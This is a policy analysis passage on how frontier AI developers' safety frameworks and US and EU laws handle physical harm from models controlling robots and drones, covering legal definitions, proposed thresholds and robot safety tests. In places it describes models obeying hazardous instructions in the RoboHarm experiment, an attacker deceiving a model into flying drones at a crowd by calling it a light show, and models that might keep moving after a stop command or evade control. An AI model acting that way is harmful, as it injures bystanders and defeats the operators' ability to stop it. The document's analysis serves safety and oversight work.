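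All of this depends on the trials being independent and the robot staying the same. A developer can learn little about other kitchens from a thousand runs in one kitchen. A new version of the model may have new faults, so the count should start again after any update that affects how the robot behaves. Clean trials also don't protect a fleet from an attacker who later replaces the software.

### An illustrative threshold

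The right-hand column below is an example of how a developer could complete Meta's draft. None of the five companies has adopted it.

| Part | Meta's draft | Illustrative text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope trigger | None of its own; the framework covers general-purpose frontier models | Every frontier model, and any smaller model that the developer releases to control machines. Test again after an update that affects machine control |
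| Capability | Directing devices towards a malicious purpose after a first human instruction | Misuse: after one instruction and with no further help, the model can direct commercial machines to a chosen person or object in an unfamiliar place. Accidents: the model can operate machines that could seriously injure someone |
| Severity bar | "Large scale", with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one attack or one shared fault, even if the injuries happen on different days |
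| Test and pass mark | A simulated task, then possibly a real one; no pass mark | Misuse: the model reaches the threshold if it completes 15 of 20 simulated tasks within ten tries each, unless it then fails in controlled real-world tests. Accidents: no fleet grows beyond 100 robots until the model has 3 million clean simulated trials and 300,000 clean supervised real ones |
| Safeguards | Possible monitoring for weaponisation | Checks on customers who control many machines; limits on speed and force that the model can't change; a separate stop control; signed updates that go to 1% of a fleet first |
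| Reporting duty | None specific to physical autonomy | Publish the number of trials and failures before release, and report any serious injury within 15 days |

The severity threshold uses figures from California's law, but it totals all injuries with the same cause, so a fault that hurts a few people a day in different cities can still reach it.

The safeguards go further than Meta's suggestion to look for queries from people who seem to be trying to coordinate or control physical systems. Such monitoring could catch an attacker who asks openly for help with a swarm, but not one whose request looks like a farmer's. It does nothing about accidents, and if Meta releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model where Meta can't see the queries.

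Training a model to refuse isn't enough either. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports on RoboHarm, an experiment in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms received hazardous instructions. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A speed or force limit built into the machine works whether or not the model refuses.

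Sending updates to 1% of a fleet first would do the most to limit the harm from a fleet-wide fault. In the version of scenario B in which one robot in five gravely injures someone, stopping after the first 100 robots would cut the number of people injured from 2,000 to 20. Having robots install only updates that carry the maker's digital signature would also make it harder for an attacker to replace the software. A model developer could require both measures in its contracts with robot makers, but it would have little control over someone who had downloaded the model's weights.

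Some current models would probably reach the misuse threshold immediately, so developers would have to add checks for customers who use drones legitimately. They could delay this by requiring success on the first try instead of within ten tries. But if a model succeeded on its first try 75% of the time, an attacker with ten drones would almost certainly hit the target at least once, as long as the drones' failures were independent.

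## What frontier AI laws require on physical harm

Unlike the companies' voluntary policies, California's SB 53 expressly covers violent conduct by an unsupervised AI model. A drone attack carried out by a model probably fits its definition of catastrophic risk, but a robot accident that harms many people probably doesn't. Even so, a developer may have to report an accident that injures only one person.

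### California's definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the statute. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a foreseeable and material risk of the developer's work on a frontier model, or of its storage, use or deployment of one.
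2. That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act in certain ways without meaningful human oversight. The last of these covers cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

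A robot fleet could easily cause that much harm. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. A fleet of 10,000 robots would reach that total if about 0.5% of them each killed or seriously injured one person. Accidents in separate homes over a year probably wouldn't count together, because each is its own incident. But the statute doesn't define "single incident", so it is less clear whether a fault that injures people in several cities over a week would count as one.

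The fourth condition doesn't mention robots, but it doesn't limit violent conduct to software. The law defines an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

Two of the law's exclusions matter for machines. The first is lawful activity of the federal government, which would include most uses of armed drones by the US military. The second is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. This second exclusion would apply if a warehouse robot fell on someone because its conventional balance software failed, even if a model had chosen the robot's route.

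### Whether a robot can commit assault

Murder and assault depend on what the person was thinking as well as what they did. Murder in California requires malice, which means an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. Assault is an unlawful attempt to injure someone violently. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the attacker wanted to injure anyone, but the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* (2001) that recklessness isn't enough. The attacker must know the facts that make the act likely to result in force against someone. Many unintended killings are instead manslaughter, which isn't on SB 53's list.

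The statute gives no guidance on how to apply this to a machine. On a strict reading, something inside the model must function as knowledge or intention, which would be very difficult to prove. On a looser reading, a court would ask what crime a human who behaved the same way would normally have committed. The looser reading seems a better way to measure conduct, because the statute refers to conduct "committed by a human" and courts already infer people's intent from their behavior.

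Even the looser reading leaves out most accidents. A driver commits assault by steering at people they see on the pavement, but not by failing to notice a pedestrian. Similarly, the definition would exclude a faulty update that stops delivery robots from recognising people, but might include one that leaves recognition intact and makes the robots treat people as obstacles to push aside. The best evidence would therefore be a robot's records of what it detected.

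The legislature's findings are some evidence that it had accidents in mind, since they mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But the examples that follow are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a general finding can't add manslaughter to a specific list of crimes. Illinois has adopted the same definition, and its House Democrats describe one of the definition's targets as "AI-assisted violent crimes". That suggests deliberate violence, although a party's summary of a bill is weak evidence of how a court would read it.

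### Scenarios B and C under the California definition

The table applies the definition to the robot fleet and the drone attack. It assumes that the fleet gravely injures 100 people, that the drones kill 200, and that a frontier model controls the machines in both cases.

| Condition | B: faulty update | B: attacker takes over the fleet | C: drones flown at a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
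| Single incident | Probably, since one update causes all the injuries within an hour | Probably | Yes |
| No meaningful human oversight | Yes, unless remote operators can step in | Depends on how closely the attacker directs the robots | Yes, if the attacker gives one instruction and leaves |
| Murder or assault if a human did it | Probably not | Probably, if the model recognises the people it hits | Yes, unless the attacker has disguised the purpose |
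| Evading control | Only if the model resists attempts to stop it | Probably not, since the attacker is the one evading control | No, because the model obeys its user |
| Result | Probably outside | Arguable | Probably inside |

Scenario C fits the definition because a human pilot who knowingly flew drones into a crowd would be guilty of murder. Under the oversight condition, however, an equally deadly attack may fall outside the definition if the attacker watches the video feed and corrects the drones' course, because a human is then supervising the model.

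Deception could also change the result. Suppose the attacker supplies the coordinates and tells the model that it is flying a light show. A human pilot who believed this wouldn't be committing murder, at least until they saw the crowd. The attacker would still be guilty, but SB 53's definition depends on the model's conduct.

If the attacker in the hijacked version of scenario B kept the frontier model and gave it new instructions, the case resembles scenario C. If the attacker replaced the model with a simple program that drives towards anything warm, the definition doesn't apply, because no frontier model is in use.

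The risk must also be foreseeable and material. Now that GPT-6 Astra has passed every task in Drone-Bench, a developer would struggle to argue that a model flying a drone at a person was unforeseeable. The developer could more easily argue that its own model doesn't add a material risk.

### What a developer must do about the risk

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must then comply with that framework. The law doesn't set capability thresholds itself, for robots or anything else. If a framework includes no test for violent conduct by machines, the state can challenge it as incomplete, but can't cite a test that the law prescribes.

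The rules on transparency reports are more concrete. When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report listing the kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. For a version of Gemini that produces robot movements, the developer would have to list those movements as an output, provided the model still meets the law's definition of a frontier model. Supplying a model to another company mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a trial with a few robot makers might not require a report.

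### Reporting a single injury

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of harm for incident reporting than for catastrophic risk. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of people harmed and no requirement that the injury be serious.

The statute doesn't define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading the control", so loss of control probably means something broader. A robot that keeps moving after its owner tells it to stop is out of control even if the model isn't trying to evade anyone.

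In scenario A, if the parents could have stopped the household robot at any time, they probably hadn't lost control of it, so the developer wouldn't have to report the accident. If the model kept the robot walking after a command to stop, the case for a report would be strong.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, is also a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. In the case of the hijacked fleet, if the attacker altered the weights on the robots and one person broke a wrist as a result, the developer would have to report it, whether or not the incident involved murder, assault or loss of control. Replacing only the ordinary software around the model wouldn't count.

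A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These duties fall on the frontier developer, which may learn of an accident after others do. A robot maker that buys access to Claude or Grok has no reporting duty under this law unless it is also a frontier developer. OpenAI looks for incidents in support tickets, press reports and activity outside its own platform, among other places. xAI also lists "downstream providers" as a source of reports, which would include a company that builds Grok into a robot. Members of the public can report incidents directly to the state.

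The public might learn very little from an incident report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois will apply almost the same rules as California from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt this template. All three laws share a definition of critical safety incidents, so one injury can be reportable in all three states.

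The shared wording could still produce different results, because the states define assault differently. In New York, a person can commit third-degree assault by injuring someone recklessly, or by injuring someone with a dangerous instrument through criminal negligence. A heavy delivery robot could count as a dangerous instrument. If a human operator who caused the same collisions would have been criminally negligent, Scenario B's faulty update is more likely to meet the definition in New York than in California.

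Illinois law supports the opposite conclusion. Assault there means knowingly making someone reasonably fear that they are about to be struck, while actually striking them is battery, which isn't on the list. Read literally, the definition would cover a robot that charges at someone who sees it coming but might not cover one that injures someone from behind. A court could avoid this result by giving "assault" one general meaning, which would make sense because the states copied the definition from one another.

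New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a framework that "describes in detail" how a developer "handles" the listed matters, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives regulators a better basis for objecting to a vague paragraph about loss of control. But the Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and the robot maker is the obvious candidate after a robot accident.

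Both states require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. That period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation of a crash before reporting it. Both states also allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires covered developers to publish a framework and commission a yearly independent audit, but only from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could notice that a framework ignores violent conduct by machines, but the Act doesn't require a separate opinion on which risks the framework should cover.

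### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules are less specific about violence but much better suited to accidents. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined in July 2025, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

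The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A robot accident doesn't clearly belong to any of them. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That would cover a fleet of vehicles that stopped responding to its operators' commands, but not one that drove badly while still under their control.

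But signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four that the Code names. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises this as a structured process that runs alongside the assessment of those four. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then examines the nature and sources of each. The sources in the Code's appendix include a model's ability to control physical systems, which is a capability, and its access to them, which is an affordance. A recital to the AI Act also gives the capacity to control physical systems as an example of what developers should consider.

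A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. A single scalded child doesn't meet that test. Scenario B could, because one faulty model can reach thousands of robots from several manufacturers. Scenario C is less certain, though a model that lets any customer carry out such an attack creates a risk that extends far beyond the first crowd. The test sets no minimum number of deaths and applies whether or not a person or an AI system intended harm.

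Once a signatory identifies a systemic risk, it must analyse it, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back the model if the risk is too high. The weakness is that developers identify the risks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored most developers near zero on their commitments to find previously unknown risks. xAI has since adopted the Code's process almost step by step, but the main risks in its framework are still the four specified in the Code.

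The EU's incident rules also cover accidents that the American laws would miss. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, even without a loss of control. The Code gives signatories 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, starting when they learn that their model was involved. If the burn in scenario A was severe and a covered model chose the route, the developer would probably have to report it.

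Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These models include Gemini 2.0, the basis of the first Gemini Robotics model.

### How the companies used the legal terms

OpenAI copied most of California's language into its governance framework but changed it in two places. It gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while the statute also counts serious injuries. A robot fleet that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet the legal threshold but not match OpenAI's example. The narrower example can't reduce OpenAI's legal duty, and the framework adopts the statute's definition elsewhere, but it could mislead staff who rely on the summary.

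The other change affects scenario C. The statute treats violent conduct and evading control as separate grounds. OpenAI puts both under loss of control, which it defines much as the EU's Code does. A model that flies drones into a crowd on its user's instructions is entirely under that user's control. It probably meets California's definition but doesn't fit comfortably in any of OpenAI's four categories.

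xAI's wording on violence has become narrower. In the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI quoted California's definition in full and promised heightened safeguards against requests to act "as an agent or tool of mass violence". That would have covered the drone attacker in scenario C. The June 2026 version is built around the EU's categories, and the equivalent passage is about helping to make chemical weapons. xAI's legal duties in California haven't changed, but its published safeguards now fit a drone attack less well.

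Anthropic's summary of its Frontier Compliance Framework lists AI sabotage and loss of control among the risks but doesn't mention robots or violent conduct. An attack by a model that has escaped its operators would belong under sabotage or loss of control, but an obedient model in scenario C raises the same difficulty for Anthropic as for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes federal duties for a similar set of risks, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

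Google DeepMind has no separate compliance document, so its Frontier Safety Framework must also meet California's legal requirements. None of the framework's capability levels addresses open violence by a model that controls machines.

Meta's entry on physical autonomy comes closest to California's wording on violent conduct. Meta leaves this risk out of its current commitments because testing is too undeveloped, but SB 53 has no exception for risks that are difficult to test. If the risk is already foreseeable and material, Meta has to explain how it assesses and limits it. Meta could reply that its models don't yet pose a material risk, and results from its proposed drone test would best support that reply.

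## What the companies tested when their models controlled robots

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests in which their models controlled real robots. Neither company's safety framework has a threshold for controlling machines, so neither framework would require the company to hold a model back, even after a very bad result. Most of the tests measure whether a robot can finish a task or whether a model understands a danger, and very few measure how often a robot would hurt someone.

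### Google DeepMind's robot models

Google DeepMind has released several rounds of robot models since *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the family. The newest are three models that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced on 30 July:

- Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid, from its feet to its fingers.
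- Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") plans a task and calls on a vision-language-action model or other software to carry out each step.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection.

Any developer can use ER 2, but only selected partners can use the two models that produce movements. All three came out after version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework added modality to the company's checks on new versions. Google DeepMind (2026) released the previous planning model, ER 1.6, on 14 April, three days before version 3.1.

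Google DeepMind publishes model cards, which are short documents on how it made and tested each model. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers harmful content and robot safety, and *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists physical tests such as collision rates. Neither card reports whether the model came near a Critical Capability Level. In November 2026, the company's list, *Model cards*, had no card for the full Gemini Robotics 2 model, although that model has the widest range of movement. Parada refers readers to a separate technical report for more detail on safety.

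Google DeepMind's rules may allow ER 2 to go without a framework result of its own. They require a new assessment for a version of an existing model only if it has changed in a way that matters to the listed risks, and ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. But for other models, the company has explained why it relies on another model's result. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Gemini 3 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level, and that Google DeepMind can rely on this result for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash is less capable. The ER 2 card has no such explanation. For ER 2's known limitations, Google DeepMind refers robot makers to the parent model's card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. That card refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash, which is not a robot model.

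Relying on another model's test results makes sense if the new model is weaker in every way that matters, but robot training makes a model better at something its parent may do badly. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 1.5 on long tasks in 2025, planning errors caused failures 25.5% of the time with a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in charge, and 9% of the time with the specialised ER 1.5. Framework tests would have missed this improvement because they measure other things. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers CBRN threats, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment.

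Google DeepMind also ran safety tests and simulated attacks on specific robots for On-Device 2, tracking collision rates, movement quality and how well the model coped with unfamiliar conditions. Setting a limit on accidents would require such collision data, but the model card gives no rates and no maximum. The tests mainly involved stationary two-armed robots, and the company excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control from the card's scope. Gemini Robotics 2 introduces those risks because it makes a humanoid walk, crouch and stretch.

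For Gemini Robotics 1.5, the company also used one AI model to attack another. The attacking model made ordinary tasks misleading by changing the instruction, editing the image or moving obstacles, and a third model judged the response. In one case, the instruction called for salt and vinegar crisps when there were none in the scene, and the robot's model pointed to jalapeño ones instead, a mistake that could kill someone if the items were medicines.

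### How the ASIMOV benchmark works

ASIMOV is Google DeepMind's series of benchmarks that test whether a model understands physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which is built largely from hospital records. The records come from a national database to which about 100 American hospitals add roughly 500,000 short descriptions of injuries a year. One describes a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth that came from his grandmother's pill case.

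A Gemini model turns a description like this into a short scene and suggests something a robot might do, such as alerting the grandmother. Another model can criticise the draft until it is clear and close to the original. Five people then answer questions about the scene, and the researchers discard scenes if the five disagree too much. The model under test has to give the same answers as the people.

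The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Material | Task | Results from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenes | Name the likely injury, and judge whether an action makes it more or less likely | The leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; top models scored 74% on the effect of an action |
| Video | 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds | Find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
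| Constraints | 164 generated images, each with a rule for the robot | Point only to objects that the rule allows | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did worse as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 could usually name the likely injury from a written description, but GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower when it was given a video instead. Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones, a problem because robots often need small, fast models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average timing error was 0.75 seconds, which leaves little room for a rescue because a robot moving at one metre a second travels 75 centimetres in that time.

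The constraints test most closely resembles a safety rule for a real machine. For example, a model is told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and must then point to the objects it can safely lift. It breaks the rule if it points to any object that is too heavy. The best model broke the rules on 38.6% of the 164 images. With so few images, chance could move that rate by seven or eight percentage points in either direction, but even the lower figure would be far too high for a robot that lifts heavy things near people.

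After Jindal and colleagues trained a version of ER 1.5 on only 200 examples, it broke the rules much less often than before, and less often than any of the other models. They made the examples by the same process as the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test's format. A model could also get a perfect score by pointing at nothing, but the training didn't significantly change this model's pointing accuracy.

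These results are more than a year old, and newer models do better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 outperforms ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. It was less precise at finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, where it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough to overfill a cup.

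Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how well a planning model supervises other software. The model has to refuse unsafe actions, recognise when a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. A planner with these skills might have prevented the accident in scenario A, in which a household robot scalds a child.

### Why a good score isn't a safety limit

The model cards and launch posts compare scores with those of other models but don't give a minimum score for releasing a robot model. Choosing a minimum would be difficult because ASIMOV measures the rate of wrong answers. Estimating injuries from that rate would require knowing how often a robot faces such a question and how often another safeguard catches the mistake.

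Industrial safety standards are based on the rate of dangerous failures. ISO 13849, which Jindal and colleagues name as a standard that AI systems should eventually meet, sorts safety functions into performance levels. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 10,000 robots each worked ten hours a day, that would mean fewer than one dangerous failure of the safety function every ten days, on average, across the fleet.

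Task success rates can be even more misleading than a benchmark of safety knowledge, because a company that publishes only success rates would count unsafe successes in its model's favour. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), an outside test, GPT-5 completed the most tasks when planning for robots, but 40.99% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had a better safety rate.

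### Project Fetch

Anthropic has tested how well its general models handle robots. In August 2025, it randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team got a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. Anthropic also uses this method, called an uplift study, to assess biological risks.

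The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect information online misled the other team, which gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the program showed the driver occasional still images instead of live video. Neither team got the robot to fetch the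 ball by itself.

A robot also nearly injured someone during the experiment. The team with Claude told its robot to move at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off in time. The other team couldn't have made this mistake because it hadn't yet connected to its robot. This was the only reported danger, and it came from the team that was making faster progress, which is what uplift studies usually measure.

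There was only one team on each side, so the result could partly reflect who was on which team. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would slow other people.

In the follow-up, published in June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same programming tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, but otherwise the model worked alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without.

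Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but didn't control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. The tasks didn't require the model to develop the low-level control that moves the robot's legs.

Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve Claude's robotics skills, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress in its models. A developer can therefore make a model much better at controlling robots without meaning to. A company that tests for this ability only when it launches a robot product could release several general-purpose models that have it before running the first test.

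### How Anthropic connected the tests to its policy

Anthropic linked the first experiment to its Responsible Scaling Policy through the threshold for automated AI research. It said that if its models approached that threshold, it would need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware, because this skill might improve abruptly. On that reasoning, robotics becomes a concern when a model gets very good at AI research rather than at controlling robots. The account of the follow-up doesn't mention the policy.

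Anthropic's tests of AI research ability have included one robot task. Claude has to train a small model to control a four-legged robot, and Anthropic tests that model in simulation. The task is meant to measure Claude's skill at machine learning, so the result would have meant the same for Anthropic's safety policy if the task had used a video game character instead of a robot.

Anthropic's drone experiments come closer to suggesting a limit. Anthropic expects pressure to reduce human oversight once models reliably match the baseline set by people working with AI, because companies will then see a human supervisor as a cost. GPT-6 Astra has since passed that baseline on every task. Anthropic calls for developers, civil society and governments to agree on norms for such models, but it doesn't name any threshold in its own policy that these models would cross.

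### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019 but had closed its robotics team by 2021. It later worked with the humanoid maker Figure, which ended the partnership in February 2025. OpenAI has since rebuilt its robotics team.

OpenAI's most relevant physical experiment was with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The companies reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated cloud laboratory, read the results and planned the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

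This resembles the setup in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology, which includes a model connected to laboratory equipment, except that the protein was harmless and people helped the model. OpenAI could therefore use harmless experiments to measure how much of a laboratory process a model can complete without help. The biology tests in GPT-5's August 2025 system card relied mainly on questions and written problems.

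Organisations other than OpenAI have done most of the published tests of its models on moving machines, including the drone and humanoid benchmarks. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a drone that followed someone around a house, using programs built with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

Meta published robot results for V-JEPA 2, its world model, in June 2025. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. These figures don't separate harmless failures, such as missing a cup, from dangerous ones, such as hitting a person's hand.

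Meta's preparedness report on Muse Spark Contemplating covers only the three formal categories in Meta's framework. Physical autonomy is not one of them, so Meta could complete the report without the drone test it had outlined for physical autonomy.

Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, added Grok to its cars in July 2025 as a voice assistant that couldn't give the car commands. Later that year, Tesla allowed Grok to set navigation destinations. The car may go to the wrong place if Grok misunderstands an address, but Tesla's own driving software still controls the steering and brakes.

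Musk has also talked about connecting Grok to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. If Grok could direct the robot's hands, it could do much more than it can in a car, even if the model didn't change. xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, reports tests of harmful requests, deception, dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and hacking. Grok doesn't operate a vehicle or a robot in any of these tests.

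### Rules for customers and robot makers

Usage policies fill some of these gaps, but they mostly take effect after a release. Anthropic has controls for autonomous physical actions, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits the development, purchase or use of weapons. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models prohibit activities that risk death or injury, such as operating heavy machinery and transport technology. All these rules would forbid the attack in scenario C, where an untrained attacker has a model fly drones at a crowd. A company could close the attacker's account if it noticed in time, but Meta can't do that to someone who has downloaded a Llama model and runs it privately.

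Google DeepMind prohibits using ER 2 in safety-critical work. This includes health care, transport and other areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The ban arguably covers a robot that carries boiling water around a child. If so, the company has dealt with scenario A by forbidding it, which makes the customer responsible without improving the robot's safety.

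A company can also set limits in an individual contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that Anthropic entered a $100 million contest in early 2026. It proposed that Claude turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a fleet of drones, without choosing targets, and that people be able to shut the system down. Anthropic didn't win. The limits reflected its view that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. Unlike a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which would apply to the model itself, these limits would have applied only to one customer's system.

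Google's AI Principles cover all of the company's AI work, and Google DeepMind describes the Frontier Safety Framework as a way to develop AI consistently with them. Since February 2025, the principles have called for human oversight and for projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Before then, they also ruled out weapons. Google could cancel a dangerous robot project under these principles, but they don't specify a test result that would require it to.

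Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides robot safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes that another may cover. Semantic safety includes recognizing that it is unsafe to hand a child a hot drink. Physical safety includes avoiding collisions and limiting force, while operational safety concerns how people set up and run the robot. Google DeepMind has recommended this kind of layering since its first model that runs on the robot itself. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* also warns that people might find new ways to get around a robot model's safety training.

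These layers can prevent accidents that no capability threshold covers, but Google DeepMind leaves much of this protection to others. It recommends that robot makers add their own motion controllers and hardware safety mechanisms, and it tells people who test its models that they are responsible for using them safely. It also warns that the models' ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

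### Tests by release

The table covers the main models and experiments. "Framework evaluation" means a test for the dangers in the company's safety framework.

| Model | Physical tests reported | Framework evaluation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | Task success on real robots, ASIMOV-2.0 and automated attacks | None in its model card |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Following safety instructions, detecting people and stopping a humanoid | None in its model card; based on Gemini 3.5 Flash |
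| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | Collision rates, movement quality and unfamiliar conditions, without published safety figures | None in its model card |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Demonstrations of whole-body control and dexterity | No model card in the company's list in November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Robot dog, with and without Claude's help | Project Fetch linked the result to the threshold for AI research |
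| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Robot dog, with Claude working almost alone | The robot test was separate from the framework |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Simulated and real drone flights | The drone test was separate from the framework |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Automated laboratory experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Robot arms picking up and placing objects | None with its robot results |
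| Muse Spark Contemplating (2026) | Physical autonomy is not one of the report's categories | Chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control |
| Grok 4 (2025) | None in its model card | Biological and chemical knowledge, hacking and deception |

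## Arguments for and against leaving robots out

OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for deciding which risks belong in their frameworks. Most robot accidents are not severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Meta accepts that a model in control of machines could cause a catastrophe, but leaves this risk out because it considers the available tests too undeveloped. The case for leaving robots out is strong for household accidents but much weaker for large fleets and drones.

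### The criteria for admitting a risk

OpenAI tracks an area of ability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
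- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) couldn't produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

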